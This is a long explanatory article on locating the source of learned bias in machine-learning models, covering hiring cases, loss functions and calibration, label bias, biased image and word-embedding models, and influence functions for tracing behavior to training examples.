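# Locating the Fault When a Model Faithfully Reproduces an Unwanted Pattern

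## What does it mean for a model to learn an unwanted pattern faithfully?

Machine-learning models take their behavior from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote, so a model can learn its examples correctly and still do something nobody wanted. Ordinary software seldom fails this way. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and its managers favored men over equally qualified women throughout. A model that predicts those decisions well will rank men above equally qualified women. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in the data, the quantity that training optimized, the way the model extends its examples to new people, or the decision to use the model at all.

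The best-known real case is Amazon's. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés Amazon had received over a decade, most of them from men. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's".

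It is less clear than people usually assume that these models learned any pattern faithfully. Training on résumés mostly from men would not by itself lead a model to penalize women. Either the women who applied must also have fared worse than the men, or the models must have scored people by their resemblance to earlier applicants, and Dastin's account does not settle which. His sources also told him that the models often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results, which we would not expect from models that copied past decisions well.

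An older program fits the description better. Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote it for the initial screening of applicants. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, he analyzed how the staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The score took into account sex and also race, which the school inferred from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The editorial concluded that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. A person did the fitting, so the program wasn't trained in the modern sense, but the logic is the same. Because the correlation concerns overall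 grades, the program's penalty for being a woman could still have been somewhat larger or smaller than the panel's.

### Why a well-trained predictor copies its data

Training data are the examples a model learns from. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's prediction missed an example, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the loss small. A résumé scorer may be trained this way once, but large language models go through several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of material, and a language model learns to predict each next piece of text. The result is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a company's own files on applicants. Developers may then train on preferences or rewards,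 where people or automatic checks judge the model's outputs and training makes the favored ones more likely. In deployment, somebody puts the finished system to use.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning normally use the log loss, or cross-entropy, and a hiring model of the ordinary kind would use it too. The log loss charges the model −ln q whenever the model had given probability q to the thing that happened. If an event has true frequency p, the expected loss of predicting q is

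L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so predicting the true frequency gives the lowest loss. Losses with this property are called "proper". *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) works out what follows from minimizing them.

Suppose 70 of a company's last 100 hires were men, and a model must predict the probability that a given hire is a man. If it predicts 0.7, its average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats per hire (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If it predicts 0.5, which somebody might prefer on grounds of fairness, the loss is 0.693, and if it predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.765. Training therefore pushes the model toward 0.7 whether it understates or exaggerates the imbalance.

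However, men can make up 70% of hires without being preferred. If 700 men and 300 women applied for 100 jobs, 10% of each group was hired, and a faithful model would score the two groups alike. If 500 of each applied, 14% of the men and 6% of the women were hired. The loss is then lowest when the average prediction for each group matches its hiring rate, so a model that can tell the groups apart will give the average man more than twice the score of the average woman.

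All this describes the best possible predictor, but training can find only predictors that the given kind of model can express. Błasiok and colleagues show that even logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, can minimize the log loss and still give wrong probabilities. In their example, the true probability is 0 on the left, exactly one half across a middle stretch and 1 on the right, and no S-curve can follow those steps. A model is calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome occurs in about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. Large networks plausibly meet this condition, because training would already have found such an easy improvement.

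Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the idea on language models in more than 650 experiments. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and compared that confidence with how often the answer was right. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems lost their calibration, as did many models after further training. In one family, built on Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated, while a version also trained on preference pairs (a prompt with one accepted and one rejected response) was significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes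 the loss of calibration to instruction tuning as well as human feedback, and a single family of models is weak evidence for ruling out supervised fine-tuning as a cause.

Rewards behave differently from the log loss because they can amplify a pattern, making it stronger in the outputs than in the data. If 70% of hires in the data are men and the model earns one point for each correct guess of a hire's sex, saying "man" with probability q earns 0.3 + 0.4q points on average. The best policy is therefore to say "man" every time, which turns 70% in the data into 100% in the outputs. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the earlier model, which weakens the pull toward always saying "man" but doesn't reverse it.

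Good calibration is also a weaker property than faithful reproduction. In the company with 500 applicants of each sex, a model that gave everyone a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated yet show no preference for men. The experiments on language models make it likely that pretraining copies the broad frequencies of its text, but they do not establish that any particular unwanted pattern keeps its original strength, which requires measuring the pattern itself.

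### Faithful to the sample, the world or the purpose

A model learns a pattern faithfully when the pattern is as strong in its outputs as in its training sample, meaning the particular records in the file. Such a model may still fail to match the world, meaning the frequencies among the people it will be used on, or to serve its developer's purpose, which in hiring is presumably to find people who will do the job well.

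Suppose the file covers only the head office, where managers favored men, while the branches treated everyone alike. A model that reproduces the file exactly can still be wrong about the company. Language models have a subtler version of this problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting the distribution of a body of text will in general produce a model that generates some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. For example, a model can learn the general form of statements about birthdays, but no rule connects a name to a date, so it has little evidence for a birthday it has seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthday facts. A model that reproduced the distribution perfectly would avoid these errors, but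 it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

Now suppose the file is complete and the managers really did favor men everywhere. The model correctly predicts who would have got the job, but its predictions still fail the purpose. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and stress that it arises even when measurement and sampling are perfect.

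If the men and women in the balanced company were equally qualified, a model that ignored sex would serve the purpose better than the faithful one, even though its loss would be higher (0.325 nats per applicant against 0.316). Because training minimizes only the loss, further training of the fairer model on the same records with the same loss function would make it less fair.

### Four places to look

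If the fault is in the data, the records either reflect the preference or leave out people who would have changed the frequencies. In the hiring case, the managers' decisions were skewed, so any model that predicts them accurately will be skewed in the same way.

A fault in the objective concerns what training optimized. The company wanted competence and trained the model to predict "hired", a proxy label, that is, a measurable target that stands in for what is really wanted. The record of who got hired may be flawless; the mistake was to treat it as a record of who was good. Suresh and Guttag class this as an error of measurement, but it belongs with the objective too, because the loss measures the distance from whichever label the developers chose. (Alignment researchers speak of outer misalignment when the training signal rewards the wrong thing, and of inner misalignment when the signal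 is right but the model learns to pursue something else.)

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. In a generalization failure, the training records would not contain the unwanted pattern. Suppose men and women with the same experience were equally successful in the records, but the records included hardly any graduates of women's colleges. If the model scored those graduates low, it would not be reproducing a pattern in the past decisions.

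Deployment can go wrong with any of these models, even one that predicts exactly what its makers said it would. A forecast of what past managers would have done is harmless in a study of those managers but does damage when a company uses it to reject people. The damage depends a good deal on how much weight users give the forecast. Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied solely on them. At St George's, by contrast, the computer was doing all the initial selection by 1982.

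These are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from ratings people gave them, and it rates women low. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve. Suresh and Guttag attribute his failure to the ratings, which were a proxy for actual qualification. They are surely right, but the failed remedy rules out only a shortage of women in the data. It doesn't settle whether to call the ratings bad data or a bad target, and much of the dispute over "biased data" depends on that choice of words.

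### Location, responsibility and repair

In 2020, after a tool sharpened a blurred picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The philosopher Catherine Stinson disputes this in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), arguing that bias can enter at any stage: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model, and using it.

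Stinson's more useful point here is that the debate conflates the question of where in the system the bias is with the question of who, if anyone, is morally or legally responsible for it. She calls these questions orthogonal, meaning that answering one does not settle the other. A skewed dataset does not show that the people who gathered it behaved badly, and programmers' good intentions are not evidence that their model is sound. On responsibility, she borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have seen.

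The bias at St George's came from the panel's old habits, and the program passed it on. But the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, extended its criticism beyond the panel and the programmer. It held that all staff who take part in selection have a responsibility to find out what such a program contains, and it criticized both those at the school who had no idea and those who knew and failed to report it. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

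The origin of a pattern can differ from its repair point. The origin is the part of the pipeline that, had it been different, would have kept the pattern from arising, while the repair point is where people can most easily remove it. In one of Stinson's examples, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and had not yet hired teachers for the last classes when term began. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks. The pattern depended on the uneven spread of surnames, which nobody could seriously propose changing, but shuffling the list would have spread the delay more evenly.

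A successful fix at one stage does not prove that the pattern arose there. If the hiring company adds a constant to every woman's score, the gap in the rankings can disappear while the skewed decisions stay in the file. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers can sometimes compensate for a problematic bias by technical means, and that in other cases the user of the output has to adjust for it. For instance, a recruiter who knows that the scores run low for women could review the top-scoring men and the top-scoring women as separate lists, wherever the skew arose.

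Fixing the known problems may not prevent others. Amazon's engineers made their programs neutral toward the specific terms they had identified, but Dastin's sources said the programs could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

To find where a fault originated, one has to ask what would have happened if a part had done its own job properly, not whether a later correction can cancel the result. This test can identify more than one origin for the same model's fault. The hiring model would have had no preference to learn if the managers had judged fairly, and the managers' preference might not have reached it if the developers had trained it on a sound measure of job performance.

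## Is the fault in the data, even when the data are accurate?

LeCun's June 2020 comment on the sharpened picture of Barack Obama is probably the best-known statement of the view that unwanted patterns originate in the data. The picture came from PULSE, a tool by Duke University researchers that produces sharp faces from coarsely pixelated ones. He explained that its face generator had learned from FlickrFaceHQ, a collection of mainly white people's pictures.

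Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told LeCun that he could not reduce the harms of machine learning to bias in datasets. She recommended a tutorial to him in which, according to VentureBeat, she said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics. The Gradient, an online magazine, collected other researchers' replies, most of them narrower. Charles Isbell pointed out that learning algorithms have biases of their own, beyond those in the data. Sara Hooker later developed this point with evidence on model design. Yoav Goldberg noted that systems often amplify a small bias. El Mahdi El Mhamdi predicted that a system trained on the whole American population to minimize squared error would still make almost everyone look white. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and he listed features, architecture, objective and deployment as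 others. But he held that data are the main source of bias now that networks learn their own features, and that in PULSE the bias clearly came from the data.

People could test this last claim. PULSE searches the outputs of an existing face generator, StyleGAN, for a face that matches the coarse picture when shrunk. Many different faces can match, so PULSE does not recover the lost face. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) checked several explanations for the bias. Neither changing the region searched nor restarting the search from many random points seemed to make a difference. The search succeeded somewhat less often for Black faces (79.2%) than for white ones (83.4%), but they thought this gap was too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black.

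Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, compared methods on the same data. When the generator had learned from 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. When the proportions were reversed, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and only 1% of the cats into dogs. The direction of the bias followed the data, as LeCun's remark about Senegal implied. However, a method that draws at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability, made roughly as many errors on dogs as on cats with the same unbalanced data.

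Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the pictures are so blurred that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that the most catlike picture shows a dog is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always returns the likelier animal will therefore never return a cat, while one that draws at random according to the probabilities would return a cat for that picture a third of the time.

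So PULSE's bias had at least two sources, the unbalanced faces and the way the tool chose among them. Better sampling still leaves minorities at a disadvantage. If a tool misrepresents ten cats and ten dogs in a set of 20 cats and 80 dogs, it gets half the cats wrong but only an eighth of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is a majority and the blurred pictures do not perfectly distinguish it from the rest, no method can both keep the overall proportions and misrepresent every group at the same rate. This holds even if the training data match the population exactly.

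### Wrong records, unjust worlds and unsuitable uses

The phrase "biased data" covers situations that call for different remedies. In the most familiar, the data misdescribe the world. The Dutch tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud after a model selected recipients of childcare benefits for audit, and people without Dutch nationality suffered disproportionately. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) report in *How to be fair?* that the model's training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch neighbors who had done the same thing, the data would exaggerate the difference in fraud between the two groups even if every recorded fraud was real. The researchers offer this as a plausible explanation, not an established one.

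Labels can be wrong as well as samples. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) gives the example of a dataset on schoolchildren that counts a suspension as proof of misbehavior. American schools suspend or expel Black and Latino children more often than white children for similar conduct, so the dataset would overstate Black and Latino children's misbehavior relative to white children's.

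Other data accurately describe an unjust world. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, imagine a university where systemic racism makes minority students less likely to succeed, all else being equal. The university's records accurately show this, and a model that learns from them will predict lower success for future minority students. If nothing changes at the university, the prediction will be right. Collecting more records would only make the prediction more precise. Editing the records to show equal success would make them false and deprive the university of evidence about which students it is letting down.

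In the Toronto schools case, the data were the pupils' surnames, which were accurate and did not record any injustice. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so sorting by surname also sorts partly by race. She once supervised an exam where this sorting put about 80 students in one hall, all but one of them Asian. Nobody was worse off, because the hall was as good as the others. The school boards' sorting did harm because pupils got teachers in alphabetical order, and no correction to the data would have changed that.

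### How wrong labels escape detection

LeCun's remedy suits the first of these situations best, but developers can't apply it until they find out that the data are wrong. Suppose a company assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 600 in each group are actually qualified. The assessors judge group A correctly, but in group B they wrongly mark a fifth of the qualified applicants as unqualified. The company's file therefore shows 600 qualified people in A and 480 in B. Since log loss is lowest when predictions match the frequencies in the file, the best predictor learns 60% for A and 48% for B, which reproduces the file perfectly but is 12 percentage points too low for B.

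Favier and colleagues give the general rule for errors of this kind. Let P be the true probability that a person with certain features is qualified, f the share of qualified people whom the assessors mark down, and g the share of unqualified people whom they mark up. The probability in the file is

P_file = (1 − f)P + g(1 − P).

With f = 0.2 and g = 0, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the errors do not depend on anything else about the applicant, the same factor of 0.8 applies to everyone in B, so an applicant from B needs a true probability of 62.5% to receive a score of 50%. If the group is the model's only input, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 50%, it will interview all of A and none of B.

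In a second company, the assessors make no mistakes, but only 480 members of B are qualified, and the true probabilities in B are multiplied by the same factor of 0.8. The two companies' files follow exactly the same distribution, so no calculation on a file can tell which company produced it, however many records it contains.

Testing on held-out records does not help either. Developers usually set part of the data aside and measure the model's loss on it, but the first company's held-out data contain the same errors as the rest. For group B, a prediction of 48% has a loss of 0.692 on the held-out labels, while the correct prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.722. Measured against the applicants' true qualifications, the 48% prediction has the higher loss, at 0.702 compared with 0.673. The first company would therefore keep the worse model if it relied on the standard test, whereas the second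 company would keep the better one based on the same test and the same numbers.

The file can still rule out some explanations. If the assessors mark down a fifth of the qualified people in B, no kind of applicant in B can have more than 80% positive labels. A company that found 90% positive labels among applicants in B with a certain certificate could reject this explanation. Favier and colleagues derive such conditions so that developers can check their assumptions, but a file that meets the conditions does not confirm the assumptions.

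Measures of unfairness have the same difficulty. Hinnefeld and Mammo used records of about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services, and treated the scores as the truth. They then created false labels by requiring a score of 0.7 for Black people and only 0.3 for white people, trained models, and applied six common fairness measures. When the two groups' true rates were equal, all six measures showed the least bias in the untouched data. When the true rates differed, all six showed significant bias in data that contained none, and most barely changed when the false labels were used. The study covered only one dataset and one kind of model, but the argument from the two companies is a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

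Information from outside the file would settle the matter. (Hinnefeld and Mammo define label bias as a causal effect of group membership on the label that the truth does not warrant.) In the first company, 120 of the 520 people in B with negative labels are qualified, so assessors who carefully reassess 100 of them should find about 23 who can do the job. In the second company, they should find none. But it is difficult to find assessors who don't share the original assessors' habits.

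### Do language models match real group statistics?

Language models learn from text that mixes fact and prejudice without labeling which is which. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) showed how closely a simple model could follow both. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. They used a ready-made set called GloVe, with 300 dimensions, built from 840 billion words or word pieces of web text.

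Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair, say, women's names with words about family. They replaced reaction times with the angles between word vectors. For each name, they subtracted its average closeness to family words from its average closeness to career words. They then compared men's names with women's and divided the difference by the standard deviation. The effect size was 1.81, against 0.72 in people. When mathematics and the arts replaced career and family, it was 1.06, against 0.82 in people. They warn against comparing these numbers directly, because the "subjects" of their test are words. The embeddings also reproduced the harmless preference for flowers over insects, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

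They then compared the embeddings with real-world statistics. Across 50 occupations, how close a job's name was to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job, according to 2015 US labor statistics. For 50 first names used by both sexes, the correlation with census data was 0.84. The same method also detected a prejudice about names, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes that prejudice from the accurate information about jobs.

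A correlation of 0.90 does not establish faithful reproduction, because an embedding could double every gap and keep the same correlation. Caliskan and colleagues note that GloVe substantially amplifies the signal in raw counts of which words occur together. For other embeddings, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.57 with British employment statistics, but *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) found no measurable gender bias for occupations with about as many women as men, which is evidence against a constant tilt toward one sex.

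Recent language models follow the statistics much less closely, at least when they invent people. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models write 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same sex, and GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same sex. This often exaggerated the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the models reversed it. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality, and made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the real share, although part of this gap is probably due to the official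 categories overlapping while the models almost never gave a person more than one. Three of the four models also typically gave men and women the same salary, although men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women across the occupations with usable figures.

The models also do poorly on survey data. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' forecasts for demographic groups with real survey results, and with a baseline that predicted the same average for every group. The models were more accurate than this baseline in only seven of 164 combinations, but in 134 they beat it on a separate score for structure, on which any forecast that treats all groups alike gets zero. The models had evidently learned something real about how groups differ, but their numbers were so far off that predicting the same average for everyone was usually more accurate.

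Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tried to trace these departures to the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish both its training data and its intermediate versions. They gave each version a job and a level of education and had it write about the worker. In all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations, women made up a larger share of the workers the model wrote about than of real workers. The odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after training on preference pairs and 3.1 times after training on rewards.

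The fine-tuning data do not explain this in any obvious way. They contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and the people they mention in the chosen occupations are mostly men. However, the base model's prompt was worded differently from the one given to later versions, which may account for some of the first and largest jump. Word counts are also a crude measure and could miss, for example, how the data portray invented characters.

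Labor statistics are also the wrong measure of faithful reproduction, which means matching the training text. A model that made most chefs women might be copying its text or distorting it. Gadhia and colleagues cite one direct comparison with the text, in which Thaler and colleagues found that an earlier OLMo base model amplified the associations between gender and occupation in its pretraining data. Researchers have often not tested the claim that language models merely copy biased data, and where they have, it has been at best partly true.

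### Can an accurate generalization be biased?

Even a model that matched the statistics perfectly would not satisfy everyone. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) introduces a benchmark that scores models separately on fairness and on agreement with real group statistics, such as employment and poverty rates. Philosophers disagree about whether and why accuracy and fairness diverge, and the example of 60% and 48% is a good test of their positions.

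Danks and London treat bias as a departure from some norm, and Fazelpour and Danks adopt the same neutral definition. The prediction of 48% has no bias relative to the file, but relative to true qualifications it is 12 points too low in the first company and correct in the second. A model that predicted 60% for both groups would be statistically biased in both companies because it departs from the file, but it would match true qualifications in the first. The definition clears up much of the confusion about whether an "accurate" model can be biased, but it doesn't settle which norm the company should apply.

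Louise Antony, in *Bias: Friend or Foe?* (2016), argues that biases are often useful, because finite evidence never settles what to expect next and a mind without prior leanings could learn nothing. In her view, a bias is bad when it leads away from the truth. By this standard, a bias toward assuming that groups are alike is good in the first company, where it moves the estimate for B toward the true 60%, and bad in the second. That seems right, but we can apply the standard only if we already know which company we are in. The standard also gives no reason to object to the 48% figure in the second company, however the difference arose.

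Jessie Munton's *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) finds a flaw in some true generalizations. She separates the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, the range of new cases to which one can safely extend it. People who accept a statistic also form a view, usually without noticing, of how widely and firmly it holds, and this view can be false even when the statistic is true. For example, only 48% of B might be qualified because the one college that teaches the trade refused to admit them until last year. The figure is correct for today's applicants, but a manager who takes it for a lasting fact about B will misjudge those who apply in five years. In the first company, the 48% figure is a good guide to what the assessors will write but not to who can do the job.

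Britain's school grades of 2020 are a real case that fits Munton's account. After the pandemic forced schools to cancel final exams, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. Stinson points out that if a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not predict one, whatever a pupil's own record. The school histories were complete, and Stinson places the fault in the model rather than the data. In Munton's terms, the error was to project a true statistic about past pupils onto individuals it did not fit. Munton's account is difficult to apply to machines because a model that outputs only a number has no obvious view about where the number holds. The flaw may then belong to the people who use the model.

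Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020) argues that when developers try to remove the generalization, biases survive through proxies, innocent-looking attributes that correlate with the sensitive one. Suppose the company deletes group membership from its file but keeps the applicant's district. If 90% of applicants from the north belong to A and 90% from the south to B, and the district is otherwise irrelevant to qualification, the best predictions become 58.8% for the north and 49.2% for the south, so most of the gap remains. The company could delete the district too, but Johnson warns that removing proxies may reduce accuracy, and she thinks no purely algorithmic solution exists. The example supports her, though the loss of accuracy is entirely real only in the second company. In the first, some of it is an illusion because the company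 measures accuracy against the wrong labels.

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), trace the disagreement to assumptions that people make before they look at any data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, the measurements of those qualities, and the decisions themselves. Someone who assumes that "what you see is what you get" takes the measurements as roughly right, and will accept 60% and 48%. Someone who assumes that "we're all equal" takes the groups to be alike in the underlying qualities, and will put the gap down to the measurements. Each assumption supports its own measures of fairness, and the company's file cannot decide between them. (Favier and colleagues use "we're all equal" for something else, namely that people with the same recorded features have the same chance whatever their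 group.)

A correction based on the right assumption can still fail because, as Favier and colleagues warn, it has to reach the right individuals. If the first company rightly assumes equality and changes 120 of B's 520 negative labels at random, 60% of each group will have positive labels. But only about 28 of the changed labels will belong to qualified people, and the number of wrong labels in B will rise from 120 to about 185. If the company knew the assessors' error rate, it could do much better by dividing every score in B by 0.8. The fault would still originate in the assessors' judgments, but the company would correct it in the model's output.

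Neither assumption covers the applicants whom the college turned away. Their records are correct, and the groups do differ on the day of hiring, so a company that treated the groups as equally qualified would misjudge who can do the job now. The wrong was the college's refusal, which came before any data existed. The company still has to decide how to use the 48% figure. It could use it to turn people down, or to decide how many training places to offer.

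## How can a behavior be traced to particular training examples?

A language model may be trained on trillions of words, too many for its developer to read, and most of them have nothing to do with the unwanted pattern. Training data attribution narrows the search by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. Most attribution methods start from the counterfactual question of what the model would do if an example had been absent and training had otherwise been the same.

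The obvious way to test whether a training example caused a behavior is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results. Developers can do this for a few examples but not for all of them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked with an archive of 1,412,846 New York Times articles. Testing each article this way would take almost 27 years if each training run took ten minutes.

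### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Koh and Liang adapted them from robust statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with weights θ. Training on n examples finds the weights θ* that minimize the average loss, R(θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimize

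R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

θ(0) is the trained model. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so θ(−1/n) is the model that retraining without z would produce.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Because this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must be zero as well. At ε = 0 that gives

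H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0.

H is the Hessian of R, a table of second derivatives. It records how the slope for each weight changes as each of the weights moves, which is to say how sharply the loss curves. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A training example's gradient shows which way the example pushes the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian shows how far the weights move, which is farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

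What remains is to get from the weights to the behavior. Let φ(θ) be any number that measures the behavior and changes smoothly with the weights, such as the loss on a particular output or the gap between men's and women's average scores. By the chain rule, φ changes at the rate −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*), where ᵀ means that one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the behavior is

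Δφ ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Everything on the right comes from the one model that the developer has already trained.

Suppose a company considered four women and hired one, so its records are 0, 0, 0, 1. The model has a single weight θ, its estimate of the women's hiring rate, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 0.25. For the hired woman's record, the gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the Hessian is 1 because the slope θ − x rises at the same rate as θ. Adding weight ε to that record therefore changes the estimate at a rate of dθ/dε = 0.75, so removing the record (ε = −¼) should lower the estimate by 0.1875. The true drop is 0.25, because the other three records are all 0.

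The influence function underestimates the change because it is a linear approximation. In this example, the exact solution is θ(ε) = (0.25 + ε)/(1 + ε), a curve that gets steeper as ε falls from 0 to −¼. Removing one of the four records also removes a quarter of the loss's curvature, but the formula still uses the original value of 1. Dividing the predicted change of 0.1875 by the true curvature of 0.75 gives the actual change of 0.25. With 1,000 records, the prediction for removing one would be only 0.1% too small. But unwanted patterns usually depend on many records, and if the company removed 250 of the 1,000 at once, the prediction would again be 25% too small.

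The choice of φ determines what the score explains. If the company also considered four men and hired two, and the model has a separate weight for each group, φ can be the gap between men's and women's hiring rates. The formula then predicts that removing the hired woman's record would widen the gap by 0.1875 and removing a hired man's would narrow it by 0.125.

A record with a high score supports the pattern, but the record may still be true. In the earlier example, a company's assessors wrongly marked down a fifth of the qualified applicants in group B, so 120 of the group's 520 negative labels were false. If group membership is the model's only input, all 520 records have the same gradient and therefore the same score. Influence functions cannot identify the 120 false labels or distinguish this company from the one whose identical file was correct.

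Wrong labels are easier to find when they contradict similar examples. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) randomly mislabeled a fifth of a set of handwritten digits. To find the wrong labels, they ranked the images by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same image, reasoning that training on a mislabeled image mostly helps the model predict that image's own label. The same search could help the company only if something else in its file showed who was qualified.

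### Tracing a bias to newspaper articles

Brunet and colleagues ran an early test of influence functions on a social bias. They trained GloVe word embeddings on the New York Times archive and applied the association test of Caliskan and colleagues to 32 words for men, women, science and the arts. The science words were closer to the male words and the arts words were closer to the female words, with an effect size of 1.14.

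GloVe learns two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Brunet and colleagues treated the context vectors as fixed when they estimated influence, which gave each word its own 200-by-200 Hessian instead of one enormous Hessian for the whole model. For each article, they subtracted its contribution to the counts of words that occur together, estimated how the vectors of the 32 words would move, and recalculated the bias.

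Removing a single article has an effect too small to detect, because two training runs on the same text differ by more. The researchers therefore removed sets of articles and trained five new embeddings on what was left. They did this with the archive and a smaller Wikipedia collection, testing both the original bias and a harmless association (musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones) in each. In all four cases, the predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes. Of 40 sets chosen by influence, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with two of 36 random sets.

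Removing the 1,000 articles predicted to contribute most to the bias, 0.07% of the archive, reversed it. The formula underestimated changes this large but still ranked the sets of articles correctly. Removing the top 10,000 also reduced the bias in embeddings from another algorithm, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. On Wikipedia, removing the ten most influential articles cut the bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simple count of word pairs cut it by 4%.

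Many of the articles that strengthened the bias were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries of astronomers. An article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy weakened it. The effects of a few articles made little sense. For example, an events guide strengthened the bias even though it announced a meeting of a group for women in science.

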